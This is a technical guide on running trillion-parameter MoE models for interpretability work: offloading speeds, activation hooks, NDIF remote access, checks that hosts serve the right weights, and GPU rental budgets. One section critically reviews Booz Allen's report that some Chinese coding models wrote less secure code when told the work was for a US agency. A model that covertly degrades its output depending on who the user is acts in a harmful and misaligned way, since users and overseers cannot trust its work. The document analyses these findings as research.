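With enough tokens, copying whole layers to the GPU becomes faster than computing on the CPU. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how long each method takes and chooses between them. It switched to copying whole layers for prompts longer than 300 tokens on one test machine and 400 on another.

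During decode, their system divides the experts missing from GPU memory between the CPU and the GPU. They tested it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model with 4-bit experts, using eight mathematics problems at once. On one 24-gigabyte L4, only copying the missing experts to the GPU gave 4 tokens per second, while sharing the work with the CPU gave 28.5. On eight L4s, the speeds were 86.2 and 90.8. Using the CPU adds less speed there because more GPUs provide more links and more room for experts.

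Offloading can be useful even when a model fits in GPU memory. With all of V4-Flash's experts on eight L4 GPUs, Zheng and colleagues had room to cache 124,000 tokens. Moving some experts to host memory raised that to 1.1 million, which would suit a study of long reasoning.

### Measured speeds for generation

The KTransformers software now works inside SGLang. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports a test with DeepSeek-R1 on eight L20 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The system produced 87.6 tokens per second in total while handling up to 40 requests at once. Extra GPUs did little to speed up a single request. In a related test on a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3, eight GPUs were only 26 percent faster than one.

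Most figures for trillion-parameter models come from software developers and hobbyists. qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) offers heavily compressed copies of K3 for llama.cpp, which can keep experts in host memory or read them from disk. Two short news items from 0dev, *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* and *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*, summarise users' reports. DEV Community describes a forum post about running Kimi K2.5 on a desktop with Optane, a discontinued type of Intel memory.

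The smallest machine in the table below is a 64-gigabyte MacBook Pro. A program called WASTE keeps in memory the parts of the model that every token uses and reads the chosen experts from disk, according to its developers' post on Moonshot AI's K3 page. Each token needs about 17 gigabytes of experts, which take 1.3 seconds to read at the disk's measured 12.78 gigabytes per second. Reading accounts for a little over half of the decoding time.

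| Model and weight precision | Machine | New tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, BF16 | two Xeons, 2 TB memory, one A100 | 5.87 | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit experts on the CPU | Xeon server, eight L20s | 87.6, all requests | LMSYS |
| Kimi K2.5, precision not given | Optane memory, one 12 GB RTX 3060 | about 4 | DEV Community |
| Kimi K3, about 1-bit experts | 2 TB memory, eight H100s | 6.8–11.5 | qtum |
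| Kimi K3, about 2-bit | 768 GB memory, two RTX 5090s | about 4 | 0dev |
| Kimi K3, precision not given | 512 GB memory, two RTX 6000s | 0.23 | 0dev |
| Kimi K3, 3-bit experts | 64 GB MacBook Pro, experts on disk | 0.32–0.34 | WASTE's developers |

The 512-gigabyte workstation was probably so slow because it had to read experts from disk. LMSYS reports about 113 tokens per second for a single K3 request when the whole model is on data-centre GPUs.

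Published speed estimates for small machines can differ widely. For a 24-gigabyte GPU with 256 gigabytes of host memory, Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* predicts 1 to 2 tokens per second at 1.8 bits, while Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* predicts about 10 for a model of the same size and precision. A researcher should time a short run before relying on either estimate.

### Measured speeds for prefill

*Kimi K2 Thinking Native*, a KTransformers tutorial, gives prefill speeds for that trillion-parameter model in its released INT4 format. On one RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes, they were:

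| Length of text | Tokens per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 53 | 39 seconds |
| 8,192 tokens | 184 | 45 seconds |
| 30,000 tokens | 290 | 103 seconds |

Making the text four times as long added only six seconds, as expected when copying takes most of the time. At 290 tokens per second, a million tokens take about an hour. Eight such GPUs reached 1,055 tokens per second on a text of 32,768 tokens.

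Other software can be much slower. qtum used llama.cpp to collect activation statistics from a lossless copy of K3, keeping the experts in the host memory of an eight-H100 server. Processing about 122,000 tokens took 11 hours, or roughly 3 tokens per second. Each batch of 2,048 tokens took almost 12 minutes. K3's experts could cross a single 64-gigabyte-per-second link in only 23 seconds, so the CPU presumably did most of the arithmetic.

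WASTE also gains little speed from prefill. It processes at most 64 tokens at a time and reaches 0.47 tokens per second, so even a 10,000-token probe dataset would take about six hours.

### Desktop machines with large memory

Unsloth's guide to Moonshot AI's K3 lists the combined host and GPU memory that its copies of the model need. The smallest 1-bit copy needs 610 gigabytes, the larger 2-bit copy 880, and the lossless copy 1.6 terabytes. For the smallest, the guide suggests an Nvidia DGX Station, or an Apple Mac Studio connected to another machine with 128 gigabytes.

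In a Mac Studio, the CPU and GPU share one memory, so there is no slow link between them. The M3 Ultra version with 512 gigabytes of memory can read about 819 gigabytes per second. A 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 fits, and generating each token requires reading its 37 billion active parameters, which take up about 21 gigabytes, so the machine can generate at most about 39 tokens per second. Prefill benefits less, because the Mac's GPU does arithmetic far more slowly than an H100.

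The DGX Station has a data-centre GPU and a few hundred gigabytes of CPU memory, joined by a much faster link than the one in an ordinary server. That makes it better suited to reading activations from long texts, but the lossless K3 doesn't fit in its memory either.

### Hooks in offloading software

Hugging Face's Accelerate is the easiest tool for reading activations. It puts as many layers as fit on the GPU, then places the rest in host memory and, once that is full, on disk. Moonshot AI's page for K3 includes a Transformers example that turns on this automatic placement. Accelerate uses hooks to load each module's weights just before they are needed, and a researcher's own hooks still work. Code that reads the weights directly may fail, because an offloaded module's weights are absent between uses.

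Accelerate normally doesn't load the next layer while computing the current one, so the total time is the copying time plus the computing time. With an MoE model, it may also copy all the experts in a layer for a single token if the model's code stores them as one block.

| Tool | Method | Hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | copies weights to the GPU | ordinary PyTorch hooks |
| DeepSpeed ZeRO-Inference | copies weights, loading some in advance | ordinary PyTorch hooks |
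| FlexGen (2023) | copies weights for very large batches | needs changes to its own model code |
| KTransformers, original version | computes experts on the CPU | whole modules, with CUDA graphs off during decode |
| KTransformers in SGLang | computes experts on the CPU or copies layers | SGLang's own options |
| llama.cpp | computes on CPU and GPU, can read from disk | C++ callbacks and built-in steering vectors |

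FlexGen is mainly of historical interest, since it targeted the OPT models of 2022. The original version of KTransformers, which its developers have archived, uses ordinary PyTorch modules as replacements, but one module computes all the routed experts together, so a hook can capture only their combined output. Researchers who use the SGLang version should first check that its activation options work with experts on the CPU.

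KTransformers also allows some work with gradients. According to the *KTransformers* documentation, its fine-tuning software trained small matrices added to DeepSeek-V3 at about 40 tokens per second, using 70 gigabytes of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of host memory. This training already propagates gradients back through the model, but a researcher would have to adapt the software to save the gradients for individual activations.

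### What changes besides the location of the weights

Offloading by itself changes only where the weights are stored, so their values stay the same. If the GPU runs the same kernels on the same batches, the results should match those of a run with all the weights in GPU memory. CPU kernels can add numbers in a different order, which causes small differences like those from changing engines.

Some offloading software also changes the model's computation to save time. KTransformers has an option called expert deferral, which adds the output of some experts to the residual stream one layer late so that the CPU and GPU can work at the same time. For DeepSeek-V3 in BF16, Chen and colleagues deferred three of the eight experts and generated 33 percent more tokens per second. At 4 bits, they deferred six, and the average LiveBench score fell by 0.5 percent.

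Deferral changes the original model's activations at each layer, so it is unsafe for interpretability even when the loss in score is small. KTransformers defers experts only during decode, so a probe trained on prompts would be applied to answers whose activations were computed differently. Researchers should set the number of deferred experts to zero.

Low precision is the more common problem, since most small machines can't hold the released weights. The *KTransformers* documentation warns that its 4-bit conversion can cause a "huge accuracy drop" in some models, and offers alternative formats that keep the released weights. Unsloth's smallest copy of K3 has the same most likely token as the original only 79 percent of the time. If disagreements were independent from one token to the next, the two would agree on ten tokens in a row about 10 percent of the time.

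Model names and accuracy checks can hide such changes. LMSYS describes the DeepSeek-R1 in its test as an FP8 model, but the launch command uses a 4-bit method for the experts on the CPU. The command also puts 200 experts per layer on the GPUs, which would take up 511 gigabytes in FP8. Eight L20s have only 384 gigabytes, so the experts on the GPUs must have used fewer bits too.

WASTE's developers report that its token scores match those of a PyTorch reference to within a few millionths. The reference almost certainly used the converted weights too, because converting K3's experts to 3 bits introduced a 19.4 percent error in their weights, too large for such a close match with the original model. The match is therefore good evidence that the program computes correctly, but it doesn't show that the converted model behaves like K3.

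### Which studies are practical

The table estimates running times from two measured speeds. Kimi K2 Thinking ran prefill at 290 tokens per second on one RTX 4090, and DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 ran decode at 5.87 tokens per second on one A100. The prefill estimates assume that the software can combine short texts into large batches.

| Study | Tokens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on 1,000 texts of 200 tokens | 200,000 given | 12 minutes |
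| 1,000 multiple-choice questions, scored from token probabilities | 300,000 given | 17 minutes |
| Steering, two conditions with 100 answers of 200 tokens each | 40,000 new | 2 hours |
| Evaluation with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens | 500,000 new | 1 day |
| 200 reasoning traces of 50,000 tokens | 10 million new | 20 days |
| Activations for a large SAE | 3 billion given | 4 months |

Probes, multiple-choice tests and small steering experiments are therefore practical on one GPU with enough host memory, but training an SAE as large as Goodfire's is not, even though it needs only prefill.

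Agent evaluations are difficult too, because the model has to read a tool's output and generate more text at every step. When Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on coding tasks with three existing offloading programs, including KTransformers and llama.cpp, almost all sessions hit the 30-minute time limit. Their own system was about five times as fast on these tasks, but they tested it with at most eight sessions at once. If an evaluation counts unfinished tasks as failures, a time limit can make the model look less capable than it is.

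## Are results from someone else's hardware trustworthy?

A researcher without a suitable machine can use a model that someone else runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the project behind the NNsight library, accepts experiments that read and change a model's activations. Commercial hosts offer many open-weight models through endpoints, which take a prompt and return text. In both cases, the researcher relies on the host to run the right weights with the right settings. A researcher with access to activations can check this quite directly, but one who gets only text needs statistical tests and can still miss small differences.

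### How an experiment reaches NDIF

Activation patching, a common experiment, copies activations from one text into the processing of another. In an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". Replacing the layer 5 vector for the last token of "Louvre" with the one for the last token of "Colosseum" from a similar sentence changes the model's answer to "Rome".

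In the design they describe, NNsight runs such an experiment remotely as follows:

1. NNsight records the operations in the researcher's code without carrying them out. Here they are reading layer 5's output, copying one vector over another, and reading the final token scores. The operations form a graph, with links that take values out of the model and links that put values back.
2. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which adds it to the queue for that model.
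3. NDIF has already loaded the model. Every GPU that holds part of it receives the whole graph. If an operation needs values that are spread over several GPUs, NDIF assembles them, applies the operation and divides them again.
4. The researcher's computer downloads only the values that the code marked for saving.

The graph can't contain loops, so an experiment can't use a late layer's output to change an earlier layer in the same pass.

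Many people can share one copy of the model because NDIF allows only approved operations and gives users no direct access to the weights. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy.

Newer versions of NNsight no longer build a graph in advance. According to its guide, the library now extracts the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. Researchers can therefore use ordinary Python on actual values, including conditions such as "change layer 10 only if this activation is above 5". But the code has to read layers in the order the model runs them.

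The saving rule can cause mistakes that are easy to miss. If a script creates a list on the researcher's computer but adds activations to it in the remote code, the list stays empty. The guide recommends creating and saving the list in the remote code.

The practicality of remote work also depends on what a researcher saves. The table shows download times at 60 megabytes per second for data saved from Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each.

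| Saved values | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after all 126 layers | 826 GB | 3.8 hours |
| Residual stream after one layer | 6.6 GB | 1.8 minutes |
| Last token's vector after one layer | 33 MB | under a second |
| One probe score per text | 4 KB | negligible |

So it makes sense to apply a trained probe on the server and save only its scores. NNsight can also combine several passes into a session, which waits in the queue once and keeps intermediate values on the server between passes.

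### Remote and local speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, once with NNsight on a machine with four H100s and once through NDIF. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Loading, own machine | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
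| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Each experiment ran slower through NDIF, so its speed advantage came entirely from not having to load the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saved 42.9 seconds at the start but lost 0.38 seconds per batch, so a researcher with their own H100s would finish sooner on them after about 114 batches. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they would finish sooner after nine. The comparison matters less to someone who has no H100s, or who wants a model that doesn't fit on four of them.

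These timings don't include waiting for other users. A separate test simulated up to 100 people sending short requests to Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because NDIF ran a separate forward pass for each request, one after another. This is slow, but it helps reproducibility because other people's requests don't change the batch size, so they can't alter the rounding.

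The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back.

### What NDIF hosts

In 2026, NDIF's home page marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". Presumably hot models are already on GPUs and warm ones are loaded on request. In the timing test, Llama 3.1 70B loaded at about 3.2 gigabytes per second. At that speed, Llama 3.1 405B would take a little over four minutes to load in BF16. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists the much smaller gpt-oss-20b among the models it can load on demand. Researchers who want GLM-5 or a Kimi model can check the full list on NDIF's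 status page.

The service runs on Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois that the US National Science Foundation supports. NDIF's *The Fabric* says the service uses nodes with H200 and A40 GPUs. Even eight A40s, with 48 gigabytes each, couldn't hold Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits, so the two largest models presumably run on H200s. Eight H200s have room for Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 or DeepSeek-R1 in FP8, so NDIF plausibly runs both in their released formats. *The Fabric* doesn't state the precision, however, so a researcher would need to ask.

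NDIF offers its computing resources free to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. lmprobe is a separate library for training probes. Its *Remote Execution* documentation describes the limit as "US-based users" and warns that lmprobe's own remote mode isn't fully tested. Anyone can install NNsight and run it on their own hardware.

Users can follow a request through several stages, including waiting in the model's queue, running, and having results ready to download. Researchers can also submit a job and collect the results later, which suits warm models, where the delay before the first result may be much longer than the experiment itself.

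Public services of this kind are rare. The National Research Platform (NRP) hosts models for US researchers, but its managed service returns text and limits each user's concurrent requests. Users can also deploy their own model on NRP with vLLM or SGLang. They could then get activations by adding one of the tools that work inside those engines, but they would have to find enough GPUs on the platform and do the set-up themselves.

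### Checking the weights one layer at a time

Activation access allows a check that needs neither the whole model nor a large machine. A researcher can ask NDIF for the input and the output of a single layer, then recompute that layer at home from the published weights:

1. Send one text of about 200 tokens to Llama 3.1 405B, and save the residual stream before and after layer 40. The two sets of vectors take about 13 megabytes.
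2. Download layer 40's weights from Meta's release. They take 6.4 gigabytes in BF16, so they fit on a gaming GPU.
3. Run the saved input through the layer and compare the result with the saved output.
4. Round the downloaded weights to 8 bits and then to 4, and repeat the comparison each time.

If NDIF runs the released weights in BF16, the unrounded layer should match almost exactly, with small differences only from adding numbers in a different order. If the 8-bit version matches best, the host has probably quantized the model. The same check works for DeepSeek-R1, because one of its layers takes about 11.5 gigabytes in FP8.

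The check covers only the layers a researcher chooses. A few layers spread through the model, including the first and the last, would catch the wrong model or a uniform change in precision, but could miss a host that quantized only some layers. The comparison also requires the same model code on both sides. NNsight can compare the Python version and installed packages on the researcher's computer with those on NDIF's servers, which helps explain a mismatch.

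### Do commercial hosts run the same model?

Two endpoints serving "Kimi K2.5" may differ in the precision of the weights and KV cache, the serving engine, and the template that turns a conversation into tokens. They may also limit answer length differently or add their own instructions before the user's prompt.

Some of these differences have had large effects. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on different hosts, running the 2025 AIME mathematics problems 32 times on each. Several hosts scored 93.3 percent, while Amazon scored 83.3 percent and Microsoft Azure 80.0 percent. Azure scored lower because it used an older version of vLLM, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and used the default. A researcher using Azure that week would have measured weaker performance even if the weights were identical on every host.

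In September 2025, Moonshot AI released the K2 Vendor Verifier, a test for hosts of its models. It focuses on tool calls, which are a model's instructions to other software, such as a command to search a database. The test sends each host the same requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot AI's own API. It measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the model on Moonshot AI's API, and whether the calls follow the required format.

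The first measure is an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared calls divided by the total calls on both sides. If Moonshot AI's API calls a tool on 500 requests and a host does so on 450, with 400 requests in common, the score is 2 × 400 ÷ 950, or 84 percent. Even a perfect host would score below 100 percent because token sampling is partly random, so the benchmark is the score that Moonshot AI's API gets against itself.

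This is a sensible test for people who build agents, but it is weaker evidence of whether a host's copy refuses the same requests or reasons in the same way. It also uses the developer's API as the correct reference without evidence that the API runs the published weights.

### A statistical test with ten answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared endpoints with trusted copies of the models. The method collects several answers to each prompt from the endpoint and the trusted copy, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same character or token.

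Suppose a prompt asks for "yes" or "no", and each side answers it ten times. The trusted copy says "yes" eight times and the endpoint says it four times. The test works as follows:

1. It takes the average similarity of two answers from the trusted copy. Two answers, drawn with replacement, match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
2. For the endpoint, the same calculation gives 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.
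3. An answer from one side matches one from the other with a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.
4. The difference between the sides is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. It would be zero if both had given "yes" equally often.
5. To see whether 0.32 is large, the test shuffles all twenty answers, divides them into two new groups of ten and recalculates the difference, many times over.

About 17 percent of such random divisions give a difference of at least 0.32, so these answers are weak evidence that the endpoint differs. If both sides had answered 40 times with the same proportions, fewer than one in a thousand random divisions would give a difference that large. A real test gets equally strong evidence by using many prompts and longer answers.

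With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against a range of changes to the model, such as quantization, so it missed a typical change almost a quarter of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. At the usual 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce one or two such results, so most of the 11 were probably real differences.

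A difference in test results may come from another default setting or a watermark the host added, rather than a defect. A pass is also limited evidence, because it covers only the prompts tested and the host can update its software afterward.

### Using a small machine as a reference

The test needs answers from a trusted copy of the model, which a researcher who lacks the hardware can only generate slowly. Checking the host's answers takes much less work because it requires only prefill. The researcher can run those answers through a reference copy and apply the token-by-token check that Karvonen and colleagues used to compare serving engines. If the host samples randomly, it has to use a known seed and sampling method, but greedy decoding needs no seed.

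Karvonen and colleagues could identify 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 generated tokens. A researcher with enough system memory could check several answers from a trillion-parameter model in a few minutes, at the prefill speeds that offloading reaches on one GPU. The reference copy must receive exactly the same text as the host's copy, including any hidden instructions. Otherwise the check will fail even when the weights are right, so a failed check doesn't identify the cause.

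### Booz Allen's tests of Chinese models

Whether a finding is about a model or its host also matters for policy. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report by the US defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, tested whether four Chinese models write less secure code for the US government. Based on the results, it called for a ban on using such models in government and critical infrastructure.

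The tests, run in May 2026, used Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison. In the central comparison, the models wrote the same software with and without a phrase saying it was for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent with the phrase. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5 and 20 percent, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

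Booz Allen's published design doesn't establish whether it tested the models through hosted endpoints or ran the weights on its own machines, so the results might describe the hosts rather than the models. The report lists "cloud API vs. locally hosted" among the factors that varied between trials, which suggests that some models ran locally, but it doesn't identify those trials or compare the two setups. The technical appendix describes reasoning text returned in API responses, but names no host, precision or serving engine.

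How much this matters depends on the finding:

| Finding | Could the host explain it? |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder's code was less secure for a US agency | not easily, if the same host handled both conditions |
| Chinese models' code was less secure in general than Claude's | partly, if hosts used low precision or poor settings |
| Chinese models refused politically sensitive tasks | partly, through filters or hidden instructions |

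A badly quantized copy would probably write worse code with or without the phrase. Hosting could explain the gap for Qwen3-Coder only if the host treated the two kinds of prompt differently or the trials were split unevenly between hosts. An uneven split is realistic because some services send each request to whichever host is cheapest or least busy.

The reasoning text is harder to interpret than Booz Allen suggests. In one trial, MiniMax M2.5 wrote that "according to my instructions" it should not help with military systems, then wrote the code anyway. Booz Allen attributes this rule to the model's training, but it could also come from hidden instructions that the host placed before the prompt. Running the downloaded weights with a known prompt would distinguish these explanations. In another trial, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should decline a request because Falun Gong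 is banned in China. An external filter would not produce such reasoning, but hidden instructions could.

The study also has weaknesses unrelated to hosting. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. An even spread over five models, 27 phrases and two languages would give about four programs per combination. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no error bars for the 130 percent figure. The appendix says the Chinese models refused the China-related version of a task "in all cases", but its chart shows no refusal rate above 80 percent.

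Other work gives the persona effect some support. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes similar biases as intrinsic to DeepSeek-R1. According to Booz Allen, CrowdStrike found that trigger words affect the average quality of code but not every answer. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Qwen3-Coder's code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. This effect is in the same direction as Booz Allen's 130 percent but much smaller. The two figures may measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap makes 130 percent look like a poor estimate of what a US developer should expect.

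Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. A model might associate some customers with a different style of code just because of the texts it was trained on.

Repeating the main comparison on downloaded weights wouldn't take long. Booz Allen's models wrote about 460,000 lines, or roughly 450 per scored program. At ten tokens per line, 200 programs with the phrase and 200 without it would take 1.8 million tokens. A machine that generates 300 tokens per second could write them in under two hours, though models that reason first would need longer. If the gap remained, the host could not explain it.

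### What to check, trust and record

A remote user can verify some facts about a host and has to accept others:

| Question | Service with activations | Endpoint with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the published weights? | yes, layer by layer | only statistically, with a reference copy |
| What precision do the weights have? | usually, by matching rounded layers | large changes only |
| Did the host add hidden instructions? | yes, by counting the tokens in the activations | sometimes, if the reported prompt length is too high |
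| Did the set-up change during the study? | by repeating the same texts | by repeating the same prompts |
| Does the host keep or share the prompts? | on trust | on trust |

Repeating a fixed set of prompts is the cheapest of these checks. A researcher can send the same 50 prompts several times each at the start, middle and end of a study, and compare the answers with the statistical test above. This can reveal a change at the host that would otherwise look like an experimental result, but it doesn't show that the host served the model correctly at the start. Sending the prompts for different experimental conditions in random order also helps, because a change at the host then affects all the conditions about equally.

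Information from hosts can fill some gaps. NRP, for example, publishes live measurements from its vLLM servers, so users at least know which engine it runs. The precision a host states is worth recording even when researchers can't confirm it, as long as they attribute it to the host in the paper.

Besides the version details that any study should report, a paper with remote results should give:

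- the host and the exact model name in the request, and, if a routing service chose the host, its choice for each request
- the date and time of every run
- whether the stated precision and serving engine come from the host or from a check
- for an NDIF experiment, the versions of NNsight and other packages on both sides
- the full request, including the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and token limit
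- the unedited responses, with the reason each one ended

Saving the responses makes it possible to find problems later. If a host cut off answers at a limit nobody knew about, the cutoff will be visible in the saved responses but not in a table of scores.

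## What does it cost to rent the hardware for a project?

Researchers who want full control of a large model but don't own a suitable machine can rent GPUs by the hour. In late 2026, a node of eight H200s costs about $43 an hour and a node of eight B300s about $76. Researchers pay for every hour they hold the node, even when it is idle, so the bill often depends more on how long they keep it than on how much they compute.

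### Prices in late 2026

Customers can rent on-demand GPUs at a list price and stop at any time. Interruptible GPUs, also called spot or preemptible, are cheaper, but the provider can take them back at short notice. Reserved GPUs require customers to commit to a rental period in advance.

The table gives prices in dollars per GPU-hour. The first column shows late-November prices from *AI Cloud pricing*, the price page of Nebius, a large GPU cloud. The early-November medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. The last column shows US rates for July to September from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Capacity Blocks are prepaid reservations on AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

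| GPU | Nebius, on demand | Median, on demand | Median, reserved | AWS, prepaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4.50 | 3.92 | 3.26 | 5.19 |
| H200 | 5.40 | 4.61 | – | 5.97–6.87 |
| B200 | 8.50 | 7.99 | – | 12.36 |
| B300 | 9.50 | 9.32 | 5.02 | 14.04 |

The median reserved price is 17 percent below the median on-demand price for the H100 and 46 percent below it for the B300. These medians come from different sets of providers and mix contracts of different lengths, so they don't show what discount a single provider would give. For interruptible GPUs, Sarı compared prices from the same provider and found a typical discount of about 46 percent. Nebius advertises minimum interruptible prices of $0.79 for the H200 and $0.99 for the B300, but the current price can change every 15 minutes.

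List prices also vary widely between providers. On 5 November, on-demand H200s ranged from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Customers often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour, compared with an advertised median of $3.53. Prices for the larger chips can change quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200 at $6.88 on 28 November, up 14.7 percent in a week.

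A listed price doesn't guarantee that GPUs are available. Sarı's index showed confirmed availability for only 10 percent of B300 listings, 15 percent of B200 listings and 30 percent of H100 listings, though many of the others had no stock status. A group that knows when it will need GPUs can avoid this problem by reserving them. AWS (2026) lets customers reserve from one to 64 nodes, up to eight weeks ahead and for up to six months. Reservations can be as short as a day, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. The customer pays in full when booking, so a group should have its code working before the reserved period begins.

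### Why prices rose during 2026

Renting GPUs became more expensive in 2026, although prices usually fall as newer chips arrive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s had none left, and some large providers no longer rented out single nodes.

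SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, video and image generation, and open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. Memory chips had also become several times more expensive within a year, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. This reduced supply, because some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the market, since it helps arrange GPU rentals and sells market data, but providers' own price lists confirm the trend.

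赵, in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, describes two price increases at Nebius, in May and October, that together raised the B300 rate by 56 percent, from about $6.10 to $9.50. When Nebius auctioned some scarce Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300), customers reportedly bid 15 to 20 percent more than its highest previous price. AWS raised the price of a node of H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 in January and to $47.76 in July. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) covers the July increase. AWS apparently raised at least some prices again in October, since an updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists the AWS H100 rate as $5.97 instead of $5.19.

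The rental price of an H100 rose 22 percent in the month to 7 September because customers who couldn't get newer chips rented H100s instead, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). In November, Nvidia said that some customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Researchers who wrote a grant application at the start of 2026 could therefore have underestimated their GPU costs by a third or more.

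### The formula and its prices

The cost of a project is:

GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour + storage + data transfer

The hours include loading the model, debugging and waiting, as well as running the experiment. The budgets below use Nebius' on-demand prices of $5.40 per hour for an H200 and $9.50 for a B300, before tax. Nebius charges $0.08 per gibibyte per month for a shared file system and $0.0147 for standard object storage, which is slower. Moving data out of object storage costs another $0.015 per gibibyte.

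Storing the weights costs little compared with renting GPUs. On the shared file system, DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes cost about $50 a month and Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes about $116, which is less than two hours' rent for a B300 node. If a project gives up its GPUs for a few days, keeping the weights there is worth the cost, because downloading them again takes GPU time.

### A week of probes on DeepSeek-V3

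Eight H200s can hold DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. Holding the node for seven days takes 8 × 168 = 1,344 GPU-hours and costs $7,258.

Very little of that time goes to the experiment. UK AISI's small probe evaluation took 0.9 GPU-hours on a model of this size, so 50 such runs would take 45 GPU-hours and cost $243. Restarting the model 50 times, at seven minutes per start, would add about $250.

Suppose the researcher works ten hours a day for five days. The runs and the loading leave about 39 of those hours for debugging, reading results and deciding what to try next, and renting the node for that time costs about $1,700. The node is idle for the 118 hours of the week when the researcher isn't working, which costs another $5,100. Stopping it every evening and over the weekend would reduce the total to $2,160, but in a shortage the researcher may not get a node back in the morning.

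### Three billion tokens of activations

Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second per node with Kimi K2 Thinking. At that rate, harvesting activations for 3 billion tokens takes 476 GPU-hours, which cost $2,571 on H200s. Splitting the work across ten nodes costs the same, apart from the cost of loading the model ten times instead of once.

Keeping the 33 terabytes of compressed activations in object storage adds $452 a month. After about six months, storing them has cost more than computing them. Moving them to another provider or a university adds a one-time cost of $461. A group that needs the activations for only one SAE can delete them after training and harvest them again if necessary.

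The engineers' changes to SGLang saved more than a discount on the rental price could have. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have needed close to a week on the same ten nodes. A full week on 80 GPUs is 13,440 GPU-hours, or about $73,000.

A harvest is also well suited to interruptible GPUs. If the software saves each finished text to disk, an interruption loses only a few minutes of work and the time to reload the model. At the typical 46 percent discount, the computing would cost about $1,400, not including training the SAE.

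### A month of exploring Kimi K3

Renting two H200 nodes for 30 days costs $62,208 (16 GPUs × 720 hours × $5.40 per GPU-hour). Renting one B300 node for the same period costs $54,720 (8 GPUs × 720 hours × $9.50 per GPU-hour). The B300 node is 12 percent cheaper and avoids the problems of running a model across two machines, so it is the better choice for anyone who can get one.

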